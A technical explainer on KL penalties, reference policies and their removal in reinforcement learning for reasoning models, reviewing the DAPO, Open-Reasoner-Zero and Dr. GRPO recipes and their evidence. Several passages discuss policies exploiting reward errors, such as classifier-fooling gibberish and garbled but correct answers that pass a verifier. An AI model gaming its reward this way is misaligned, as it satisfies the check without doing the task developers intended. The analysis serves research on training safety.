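# Removing the KL Anchor and Resetting the Reference Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models

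## The reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For several years, developers routinely reduced the reward by a penalty that grew as the model moved away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a KL penalty towards a fixed, trusted copy is called a KL anchor.

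Since March 2025, many recipes for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have omitted the KL penalty. Others keep the penalty but periodically replace the frozen reference model with the current model. Both changes affect how far training can move a model from its starting point, and some arguments for the safety of optimized systems depend on that distance staying small.

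### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text, and repeating. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

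In each round of training, the model samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, and every response gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the expected reward for that prompt from each response's reward to get the response's advantage. It then changes the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest. The next round starts from the updated model.

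Rewards come from two different sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the older approach in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The reward model is itself a neural network, trained on only a finite set of human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used 5,000 comparisons for its style tasks, and in each one a person picked the best of four continuations.

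A verifier is a program that marks a response right or wrong without any learned judgement. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, in which the program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and compares it with the known solution, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming largely from such rewards.

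### The penalized objective and its optimum

Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, ref(y) for the probability under the frozen copy (the reference policy), and r(y) for the reward. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

KL(π, ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / ref(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Ziegler and colleagues tuned their penalty to reach 10 nats on a task where the model continued a passage with about 24 tokens of cheerful text. At 10 nats, the trained model typically assigned its own continuations about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the probability that the original model did, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

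The order of the two arguments matters. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so a policy can stop writing most of what the reference would write while the KL divergence stays modest. If the policy puts all its probability on a single response that the reference gives 19% of the time, the divergence is log(1/0.19), about 1.7 nats. It rises to 20.7 nats if the reference assigns that response a probability of one in a billion.

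Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π, ref)

where the penalty coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of distance must earn. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues state and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives. Define

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/ref(y) ) + β log Z. Put this in place of the reward in J, and the reference terms cancel:

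J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest exactly when π equals π\*. This optimum is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this result as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior.

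To illustrate the formula, suppose a mathematics prompt has three possible responses. A is wrong, B is correct and readable, and C is correct but garbled. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives A a reward of 0 and gives B and C a reward of 1.

| Policy | A (wrong) | B (right, readable) | C (right, garbled) | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
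| Optimum, β = 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 35% | 62% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.02% | 95% | 5% | 1.61 |

Lowering β moves probability from the wrong answer to the right ones. B stays 19 times as likely as C in every row because the two earn the same reward and differ only in their probability under the reference policy. At β = 0 the objective no longer distinguishes them, so any policy that splits all its probability between B and C earns the maximum reward, even one that writes only C. Where training ends up then depends on the algorithm and on chance. Because the reference policy answers correctly one time in five, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, for any positive β.

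Suppose instead that a reward model mistakenly scores one string of gibberish at 1 and everything else at 0, and that the reference policy produces that string once in a billion responses. The optimal policy produces the gibberish with probability 0.002% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.04. The gibberish becomes more likely than all other responses combined once its extra reward exceeds β times 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion. The less likely a response is under the reference policy, the larger the reward error must be for the optimal policy to favor it.

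Developers used the penalty in training from human feedback for similar reasons. They wanted to keep the text fluent, which a score for cheerfulness alone does not ensure. They also wanted the policy to keep producing the kinds of text on which the reward model was accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

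Ziegler and colleagues trained a model against an automatic sentiment classifier with no KL penalty. The model answered quite different passages with the same string of nonsense, which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Too strong a penalty also does harm. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02.

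### Policy, sampling policy and reference policy

This kind of training run involves three copies of the model. The policy is the copy being trained, and it changes with every update. The sampling policy is a snapshot of the policy, taken just before each batch of responses is generated and used only for that batch. The reference policy is a frozen copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate example responses. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from this reference.

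The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced the algorithm GRPO, nests the three in loops. The outermost loop sets the reference policy. Inside it, each step copies the policy into the sampling policy, draws a group of responses from that copy and scores them. The innermost loop then updates the policy, possibly several times, on that one batch. (With more than one pass through the outermost loop, the reference policy is also renewed, a practice with consequences of its own.)

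Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers reuse each batch for more than one update. After the first update, the responses are off-policy, meaning they came from an earlier version of the model. Some mismatch exists even before that update, because the software that generates text quickly often computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, keeps this reuse in check by clipping. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the policy and under the sampling policy. With A for the advantage, it maximizes the average of

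min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. Take ε = 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the token is 20% likelier than it was under the sampling policy. Past that point the expression is flat and the token exerts no further push. For a token with a negative advantage the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

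GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, keeps PPO's clipping but computes the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead takes a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is right, right responses get an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. *DeepSeekMath* scored its groups of 64 with reward models. Later work on reasoning, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), describes the same algorithm with right-or-wrong rewards from a verifier.

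For each token, the GRPO objective is then

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · (estimate of KL from the reference policy)

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different things. Clipping compares it with the policy that sampled the current batch. When the next batch begins, the sampling policy is reset to the current policy and every ratio returns to 1, so a rare token that gains 20% on each of fifty batches ends up about 9,100 times as likely as at the start without ever crossing the clipping range. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference copy that has stayed fixed throughout, so by then the log-ratio for that token is 9.1 nats. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the penalty still moves the policy, pulling it back towards the reference.

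Neither clipping nor the KL penalty sets a hard limit on how far the policy can move. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic constraint. Clipping removes a token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates from other tokens can still change that token's probability. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance instead of fixing β.

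The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion because it does not always refer to a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced clipping, also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient β as an alternative. That penalty measured distance from the sampling policy, so it limited the size of each update but did not anchor the policy to a reference model. It performed worse than clipping. A recipe can therefore include a KL term without having an anchor. Lambert reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using models have moved in this direction, controlling drift from the sampling policy and dropping the penalty towards the reference.

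### In the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. PPO, as used for human feedback, subtracts β log( π/ref ) from the reward at each token, adds the reward model's score at the last token, and computes advantages from the total. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity differentiated during training, as a separate term beside the clipped one. *DeepSeekMath* does this for convenience, because it keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation.

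Summing over all possible responses is out of the question, so either version estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. The obvious estimate is the log-ratio log( π/ref ) itself, which the literature labels k1. GRPO uses another, k3:

k3 = ref/π − log( ref/π ) − 1

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them 50% each while the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. The log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.41, and the k3 values are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14, the true KL divergence, but the k3 values vary less and cannot be negative. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists both properties as advantages of k3, and notes that k3 equals the true divergence in expectation when the samples come from the current policy.

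However, training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value, and an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient is not. The policy's parameters affect the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and which responses get sampled. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the change in the log-ratio, which averages to zero for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k1 in the loss, and its training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty.

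Using k3 in the loss does pull the policy toward the reference, but its gradient differs from the correct one. The correct gradient weights each sampled token by log(π/ref), while k3 weights it by 1 − ref/π. The two weights are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference. For a token that has become 100 times more likely than under the reference, the correct weight is 4.6 and the k3 weight is 0.99, and the k3 weight never exceeds 1. For a token that has become 100 times less likely, the weights are −4.6 and −99.

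Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified what this gradient belongs to. Over a single choice, it is the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(ref, π), and training against a reward then converges to a different policy:

β · ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference can be large. Return to the gibberish that earns 1 while everything else earns 0, at β = 0.1. Under the intended penalty its share at the optimum was 0.002%. Under the swapped one it is 90%, and making the string rarer still in the reference policy hardly changes that figure. The pull tops out at β, so any reward advantage greater than β outweighs it. This calculation treats a whole response as one choice and describes only where training would settle. To get there the policy would first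 have to sample a one-in-a-billion string, or reach it by way of likelier ones. Still, a price that rises with improbability was the main attraction of the anchor, and k3 in the loss does not charge it.

Reusing a batch introduces another error. The responses come from the sampling policy, so averaging over them uses the wrong distribution. The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance weight ρ, the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO automatically applies this weight to a penalty inside the reward. GRPO does not apply it to its separate KL term. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) that, because the weight is missing, the gradient of GRPO's objective does not in general match the gradient of the penalized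 objective it stands for. Their corrected term is ρ · k3.

The same factor also mends the slope, provided that the software differentiates through it. The derivative of ρ · k3 with respect to the token's log-probability is

ρ · ( k3 + 1 − ref/π ) = ρ · log( π/ref )

which is the correct weight again, for fresh and for reused samples alike. DeepSeek adopted this correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Its report blames the old estimator for noisy updates and unstable training, above all where a sampled token had become much less likely than under the reference policy, which is the −99 side of the comparison.

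The repair is correct for each token taken separately. But an early token also affects which tokens come later, and Tang and Munos note that a loss built from separate token terms misses that effect on the divergence of the whole response. Weighting by whole responses would include it, but Shah and colleagues warn that these weights vary too widely for long responses to be very useful.

The practical effect of this is less clear than the algebra. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using fresh samples throughout. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, despite the biased gradient. Putting the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. Liu and colleagues also found that k3 in the loss restrained the policy,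 but less tightly than a version with the correct gradient. With k3, the policy drifted further from the reference and its outputs became less varied. Two runs that report the same β can therefore be restrained to quite different degrees, and a comparison "with and without KL" depends on which penalty the software computed. Even with the corrected estimator, DeepSeek found that the best strength varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could give better results.

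## Three recipes that dropped the penalty and the reasons they gave

In January 2025 DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had trained from a pretrained model using automatically checked rewards and no supervised fine-tuning. Other groups struggled to reproduce the result from the published description and set out to find what was missing. Three of them released complete recipes in March 2025, none of which used a KL penalty.

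### What the recipes changed

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used standard PPO with as few additions as possible. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with GRPO, which gave poor results, and improved it one change at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed two divisions from the GRPO formula and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". All three started from pretrained-only models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and reported scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems with whole-number answers.

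| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | StepFun, Tsinghua University | ByteDance, Tsinghua University | Sea AI Lab, National University of Singapore |
| Largest model trained to a headline score | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Algorithm | PPO | Modified GRPO | Modified GRPO |
| Training problems | 129,000, mathematics and reasoning | 17,000, mathematics | Harder levels of the MATH dataset |
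| AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 50% | 43.3% |

The scores can't be used to rank the algorithms because the starting models differ. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model reached 17.9%. Dr. GRPO's model of the same size, which had extra pretraining in mathematics, scored 16.7% before reinforcement learning and 43.3% after 27 hours of it on eight GPUs.

Hu and colleagues used the standard right-or-wrong reward, with no separate reward for format. They also set the decay rate and the discount in PPO's advantage estimate to 1. Each token's advantage is then the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that point, so an early step in a long chain of reasoning gets full credit for an answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

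Both 32-billion-parameter projects sampled 8,192 responses per round. Yu and colleagues made sixteen updates on each batch, and Hu and colleagues made one. With a single update, the policy still equals the sampling policy when the software computes the gradient, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero also had no KL anchor, so the main limit on each step was a small learning rate.

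This difference also undermines a comparison that both teams advertised. DeepSeek's own model trained from Qwen2.5-32B had scored 47%. Yu and colleagues reported beating it in half as many training steps, and Hu and colleagues in a tenth as many. Lambert, reviewing the recipes in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, objects that steps are not comparable between recipes, because how much a model learns in each step depends on the batch size and the number of updates.

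Dr. GRPO corrects how GRPO handles response length and problem difficulty. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which favors longer wrong responses by penalizing each token less. For a wrong response with an advantage of −0.6, each token gets −0.0006 if the response has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00015 if it has 4,000. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions, and in their comparison incorrect responses became much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

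### The arguments for leaving the penalty out

Yu and colleagues explained in one paragraph why they dropped the penalty. They wrote that training from human feedback aims to align the model's behavior without taking it far from the initial model. But a model that learns long reasoning, they argued, "can diverge significantly from the initial model, thus this restriction is not necessary".

A KL penalty that was mild for the 24-token continuations in the early experiments on cheerful text can be prohibitive for a long chain of reasoning, because the divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. DAPO allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Suppose the trained policy typically gives its own tokens 5% more probability than the reference policy does. That is 0.049 nats per token, far less than in the early experiments, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 488 nats. *RL Can Only Reinforce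 What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04, the value from *DeepSeekMath*, as a common coefficient in training with verifiers. With that coefficient, the penalty for 488 nats is 19.5, while the reward for a right answer is 1. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.5, still half the reward for a right answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the KL penalty had served to keep the policy where a learned reward model was accurate. Training for reasoning usually relies on a rule-based verifier instead, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift", so they concluded that the penalty can be removed. This argument depends on the reliability of verifiers, which needs separate examination. If it is right, the policy can move as far from the reference as it needs to without harm, because the reward stays accurate. The DAPO argument includes no such claim about the reward.

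The other reason was to save memory and computation. Without the penalty, training doesn't require holding a reference policy in memory or running it over every sampled response. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take about 64 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, most of the memory of one 80-gigabyte GPU. The extra computation is a single forward pass per response, much less than generating the response takes. Liu, Chen and colleagues mentioned both savings and added that removing the penalty "potentially" improves performance, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero.

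The memory argument can be decisive for small teams. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, reports that it trained without a reference model solely because the policy and the reference together did not fit on the team's two H100 GPUs. The argument matters much less to a large developer. The report on *DeepSeek V4*, a 2026 model family, describes a final training stage that compares one student model with more than ten teacher models, whose weights the system keeps in distributed storage and loads when needed, so a developer with such a system has room for one reference policy.

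Hu and colleagues gave practical reasons for dropping the penalty and, unlike the other two teams, tested their claim. They wrote that a penalty in either the loss or the reward slowed training and used computation that could have gone into improving the reward. Dropping it also left fewer settings to tune and simpler code, which they thought mattered a lot as training scaled up.

### What the experiments compared

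The main test used Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues trained it in three separate runs, with no KL penalty, with the penalty in the loss, and with the penalty in the reward. They then plotted response length and average accuracy on three benchmarks (AIME 2024, another set of competition mathematics problems, and graduate-level science questions). They judged the runs on benchmarks because putting the penalty in the reward changes the training reward, so the runs' reward curves would not be comparable. The run without a penalty had the highest accuracy, and its responses grew longer.

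The paper reports the result as curves, without a table of final scores, and gives neither the penalty coefficients nor the estimator. A coefficient of 0.04 makes the penalty forty times as strong as 0.001 does, so a test at one unstated strength cannot show whether any penalty hurts or whether this one was too strong. The estimator matters too, because the plain log-ratio, when used as a penalty in the loss, exerts no pull towards the reference on average.

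The growth in response length is weaker evidence for removing the penalty than the accuracy is. With the advantage settings that Hu and colleagues chose, putting the penalty in the reward penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. The divergence per token is positive on average, so the penalty should favor shorter responses, but longer responses aren't necessarily better. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the PPO loss in the Open-Reasoner-Zero code, like those in several other public libraries, divides by response length, which biases it towards long wrong answers. This bias may have caused some of the growth that Hu and colleagues counted in favor of removing the penalty.

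Another test, in the appendix, started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the team had fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning. The run with no KL in the loss again did best, with the advantage settings of the main recipe. The experiment varied those settings along with the penalty, and its curves show training reward and response length instead of benchmark accuracy. The test is useful mainly because a fine-tuned model has more behavior to preserve than one that has only been pretrained. Hu and colleagues add that in early experiments a penalty in the reward had "significantly affected" the model's reasoning ability.

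DAPO's evidence is a table in which each row adds one change to those above it. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems.

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| + ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit (Clip-Higher) | 38 |
| + penalize responses that come close to the length limit | 41 |
| + count every token equally, whatever the length of its response | 42 |
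| + replace prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The DAPO table has no row for removing the KL term. Yu and colleagues include the term in the GRPO formula and exclude it from their own algorithm, but they do not say whether the baseline run had it. The removal may be combined with another change in one of the later rows, or all six runs may have lacked the penalty, so the rise from 30 to 50 points gives no estimate of what the removal contributed. The table shows at most that training can work well without an anchor, although people sometimes cite DAPO as evidence that it works better without one.

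Dr. GRPO provides even less evidence on this question. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero throughout and tested no alternative, which is reasonable because they were studying the two divisions. To support a gain in performance, they cite only Open-Reasoner-Zero. So in March 2025, the case that dropping the penalty improves results rested on that one team's curves.

### Distance and direction

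DAPO argues that the restriction is unnecessary because the model can move far from the reference policy. Even the premise needs some care, because a policy can become accurate without moving far in KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that writes only those right responses, in their original proportions, is log 1,000 = 6.9 nats away. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that distance is 0.28, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The optimal policy under this penalty would answer wrongly less than once in ten million responses, so in principle a penalty of ordinary strength allows near-perfect accuracy.

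A real network cannot jump straight to that optimum, because it would have to predict which of its responses will be correct. It can instead learn a general habit that makes correct answers more likely, such as working through more steps and checking them. Such a habit changes thousands of tokens on every problem, which could add up to a KL divergence of hundreds of nats. The premise is therefore plausible as a description of how networks learn to reason, though the objective does not require it.

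Researchers also disagree about how much of the behavior is new. Yu and colleagues observed that their model almost never checked or reconsidered its earlier steps early in training but did both later. They interpreted this as the emergence of new modes of reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled responses from pretrained-only models, including the one DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, and found that nearly all of the models already wrote self-corrections, with words such as "wait" and "Aha". Making an existing behavior common requires little divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy stops to reconsider at some point in one response out of a hundred, a policy that always does so, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from it.

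Even if the premise is true and a good reasoning model must end up hundreds of nats from its starting point, the conclusion doesn't follow. Very many policies lie at that distance, and one of them reasoning well is no evidence that the others do. A policy that writes only the one-in-a-billion gibberish from the earlier example is just 20.7 nats away.

Some of the changes the three teams saw in their models were unwelcome. Yu and colleagues reported that overlong responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that under GRPO's original weighting both randomness and length rose in an unhealthy way. They also found that the final reward on the training problems was often only weakly related to accuracy on new ones, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced part of the widely praised growth in length to wrong answers getting longer. These results don't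 show whether an anchor would have prevented any of this, particularly since the DAPO baseline may have had one.

Each team made a repair aimed at the specific fault: a different weighting of tokens, a penalty for excessive length, or a corrected formula. Such repairs are probably better than a general KL penalty for the faults they address. But developers can only design them for faults they have noticed, and these teams were monitoring length, randomness and accuracy on mathematics. A KL anchor also resists changes that nobody is measuring. The DAPO argument does not address this benefit, which is most of the anchor's appeal for anyone interested in safety.

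The KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy, including the changes that developers want. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training with imperfect verifiers, explains that the KL term depends only on the policy and the reference, so the penalty is the same whether the answer key marks a response correct or incorrect. A developer who increases the penalty to suppress strange solutions therefore also suppresses good but unfamiliar ones. Staying close to the reference does limit how much the probability of exploiting the verifier can change, but that probability stays small only if it was already small in the reference.

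This reply is sound but limited, and it makes the choice a matter of degree, because how much a given penalty slows learning depends on the rest of the recipe. For example, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group multiplies the reward signal by about 2.3 when one response in four is right and by about 10 when one in a hundred is, but leaves the penalty in GRPO's loss unchanged. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* illustrates this with experiments on very small models, using a penalty coefficient of 1, far above normal practice. The experiments counted how many groups containing a success a run needed to learn. Runs with both the penalty and the division needed about as many as runs with neither.

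A penalty that slows training can still produce a better model. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for models that turn questions into database queries, compared training without a penalty to training with a weak one that started at 0.005, fell to 0.001 after 40 steps and was removed after 80. The version with the temporary penalty was about 2% more accurate. Without a penalty, the policy's outputs lost their variety within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. The starting model was an instruction-tuned member of Google's Gemma 4 family, which fits a distinction in Lambert's review. He agreed that the penalty was unneeded when training starts from a pretrained-only model, which has to change a great deal to become a reasoner, but thought it could still help with a model that already follows instructions.

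A KL penalty can only preserve what the reference policy already has. When the reference is a fine-tuned assistant, the penalty keeps the policy close to behavior that developers have shaped and tested. All three headline recipes instead began from pretrained-only models, which imitate text in general and have not been trained to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests. Those runs had no such behavior to lose, so their success is little evidence of what would happen if the penalty were removed from a run that starts with an assistant.

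They did have general knowledge. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β at zero the objective makes no reference to the base model, "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during training on new ones. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that this need not happen. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, up from 83.3 before training. Its score on a harder version of the test rose from 55.1 to 74.4, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model scored 69.2.

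Part of that second gain may come from learning the expected response format, since a model that has only been pretrained can score low because it does not answer in that format. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that one Qwen mathematics model averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the questions, but 0.0% when the same questions were placed in DeepSeek's prompt template. Still, a serious loss of knowledge should have lowered scores on the multiple-choice knowledge tests, and they did not fall. Those tests do not cover refusals, honesty or the readability of the reasoning.

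### Practice since March 2025

Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025), published in May, removes the KL loss, explaining that this "effectively unleashes the full potential of the policy model" without making training less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's December report on a fully open model, drops the term "as a common practice". It adds that this allows less restricted policy updates and did not lead to over-optimization or instability.

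Software has made dropping the KL penalty the default. *ENIGMA* (2025), which builds on the widely used open-source training library TRL, notes that the KL term is off in its GRPO setup unless someone turns it on, so a researcher who never considers the question trains without an anchor. Two studies from May 2026 adopted the DAPO objective, which has no KL term, as their standard setup. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how training time grows with the length of a logical proof, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied which tokens carry the useful signal.

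*DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that call tools while reasoning, includes the KL penalty in its GRPO objective but lists the coefficient as 0.0. It describes clipping as the safeguard against moving too far from the reference policy. However, clipping does not measure that distance, and it has no effect with the single update per batch that the formula uses.

The sources cited for this consensus are not fully independent of one another. *MiMo* cites Open-Reasoner-Zero. *Olmo 3* cites DAPO, Dr. GRPO, and a report on the Chinese model GLM-4.5, and Dr. GRPO in turn relies on Open-Reasoner-Zero for evidence that dropping the penalty improves performance. Developers have since trained many successful models without an anchor, which is solid evidence that mathematics and programming skills do not require one. It is much weaker evidence that an anchor would have made those models worse, because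 most of these reports do not compare training with a well-tuned penalty to training without one.

DeepSeek is the most prominent exception. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty in the objective but varies its strength by domain. The model was trained in a single reinforcement-learning stage covering reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences. For general tasks, the reward came from another model that judged responses against a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek V4* describes the settings for its specialist models as close to those of the company's earlier work, and mentions reference models among those its training system runs. This suggests the penalty remained in some form, but does not show how strong it was.

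Smaller recipes also keep an anchor where the reward is hard to trust. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to assist with scientific peer review, and the quality of a review is much harder to check than the answer to an equation. To prevent over-optimization, it uses a fixed reference policy and a KL coefficient of 0.1, which is a strong penalty by current standards.

Counting recipes "with KL" would overstate how many have an anchor. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its GRPO baseline collapsed on tasks with rare rewards unless it included a KL penalty of 0.04. That penalty measured distance from the sampling policy, and the runs trained models from scratch, so there was no earlier model worth staying close to.

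These three recipes come from developers who publish their methods. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that the technical details of the leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, were concealed. Other developers' published recipes are no guide to whether such models were trained with a KL anchor.

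## Does an automatic verifier make the anchor unnecessary?

Of the reasons developers gave for dropping the penalty, only one concerns what the penalty protected against. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, argued that a rule-based verifier removes that danger. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The anchor keeps the policy from exploiting a learned reward model in regions where that model is inaccurate.
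2. A verifier is accurate everywhere.
3. So when a verifier supplies the reward, the anchor has nothing left to guard against.

Step 1 leaves out a second effect of the anchor, and step 2 is close to true only for some tasks. These problems don't fully justify keeping the anchor, though, because it doesn't reliably protect against a faulty verifier.

### Choosing among correct responses

A right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to every response that passes. Suppose a prompt has one wrong response and three correct ones: a short clear solution, a long clear solution, and a page of garbled text that ends with the right number. The table compares the reference policy with three policies that are always right.

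| Policy | Wrong | Short | Long | Garbled | Average reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 27% | 12% | 1% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reference, conditioned on being correct | 0% | 67.5% | 30% | 2.5% | 1 | 0.92 |
| Short solution only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.31 |
| Garbled text only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 4.61 |

At β = 0, the last three policies score the same, as does every other policy that gives only correct responses. At any positive β, the objective subtracts β times the last column, so the conditioned reference policy scores higher than every other policy that is always correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves this in general, and also proves that the optimum of the penalized objective approaches the conditioned reference policy as β approaches zero. In this example, the optimum is already close to that policy at β = 0.1,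 where it gives the wrong response 0.007% of the time.

A tiny penalty therefore differs from no penalty, because the optimal policy never produces the garbled response more than 2.5% of the time, however small β gets.

When β is small, however, the penalized objective scores the conditioned reference policy only slightly above the garbled one. At β = 0.001 the gap is 0.0037, about the same as the loss from getting one answer in 270 wrong. A real network may be unable to reach the conditioned reference policy. Suppose the best readable policy it can learn gets 1% of answers wrong, while the garbled policy gets none wrong. The penalized objective then ranks the garbled policy higher whenever β is below about 0.0027.

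*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar effect in a toy model that writes strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three. The verifier accepts a string if its first and last symbols match, which nine strings do. The policy's choice of each symbol depends only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one string. Other policies of the same type stayed much closer to the conditioned base model, but they passed the verifier less often. A weak penalty can thus fail to preserve the variety that the theory predicts, because the theory assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over strings.

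At β = 0 the objective is indifferent between correct responses, but the training algorithm is not. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for the simplest case, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable parameter. The log of the ratio between two equally rewarded responses changes in proportion to

(difference in their probabilities) × (share of responses that still fail)

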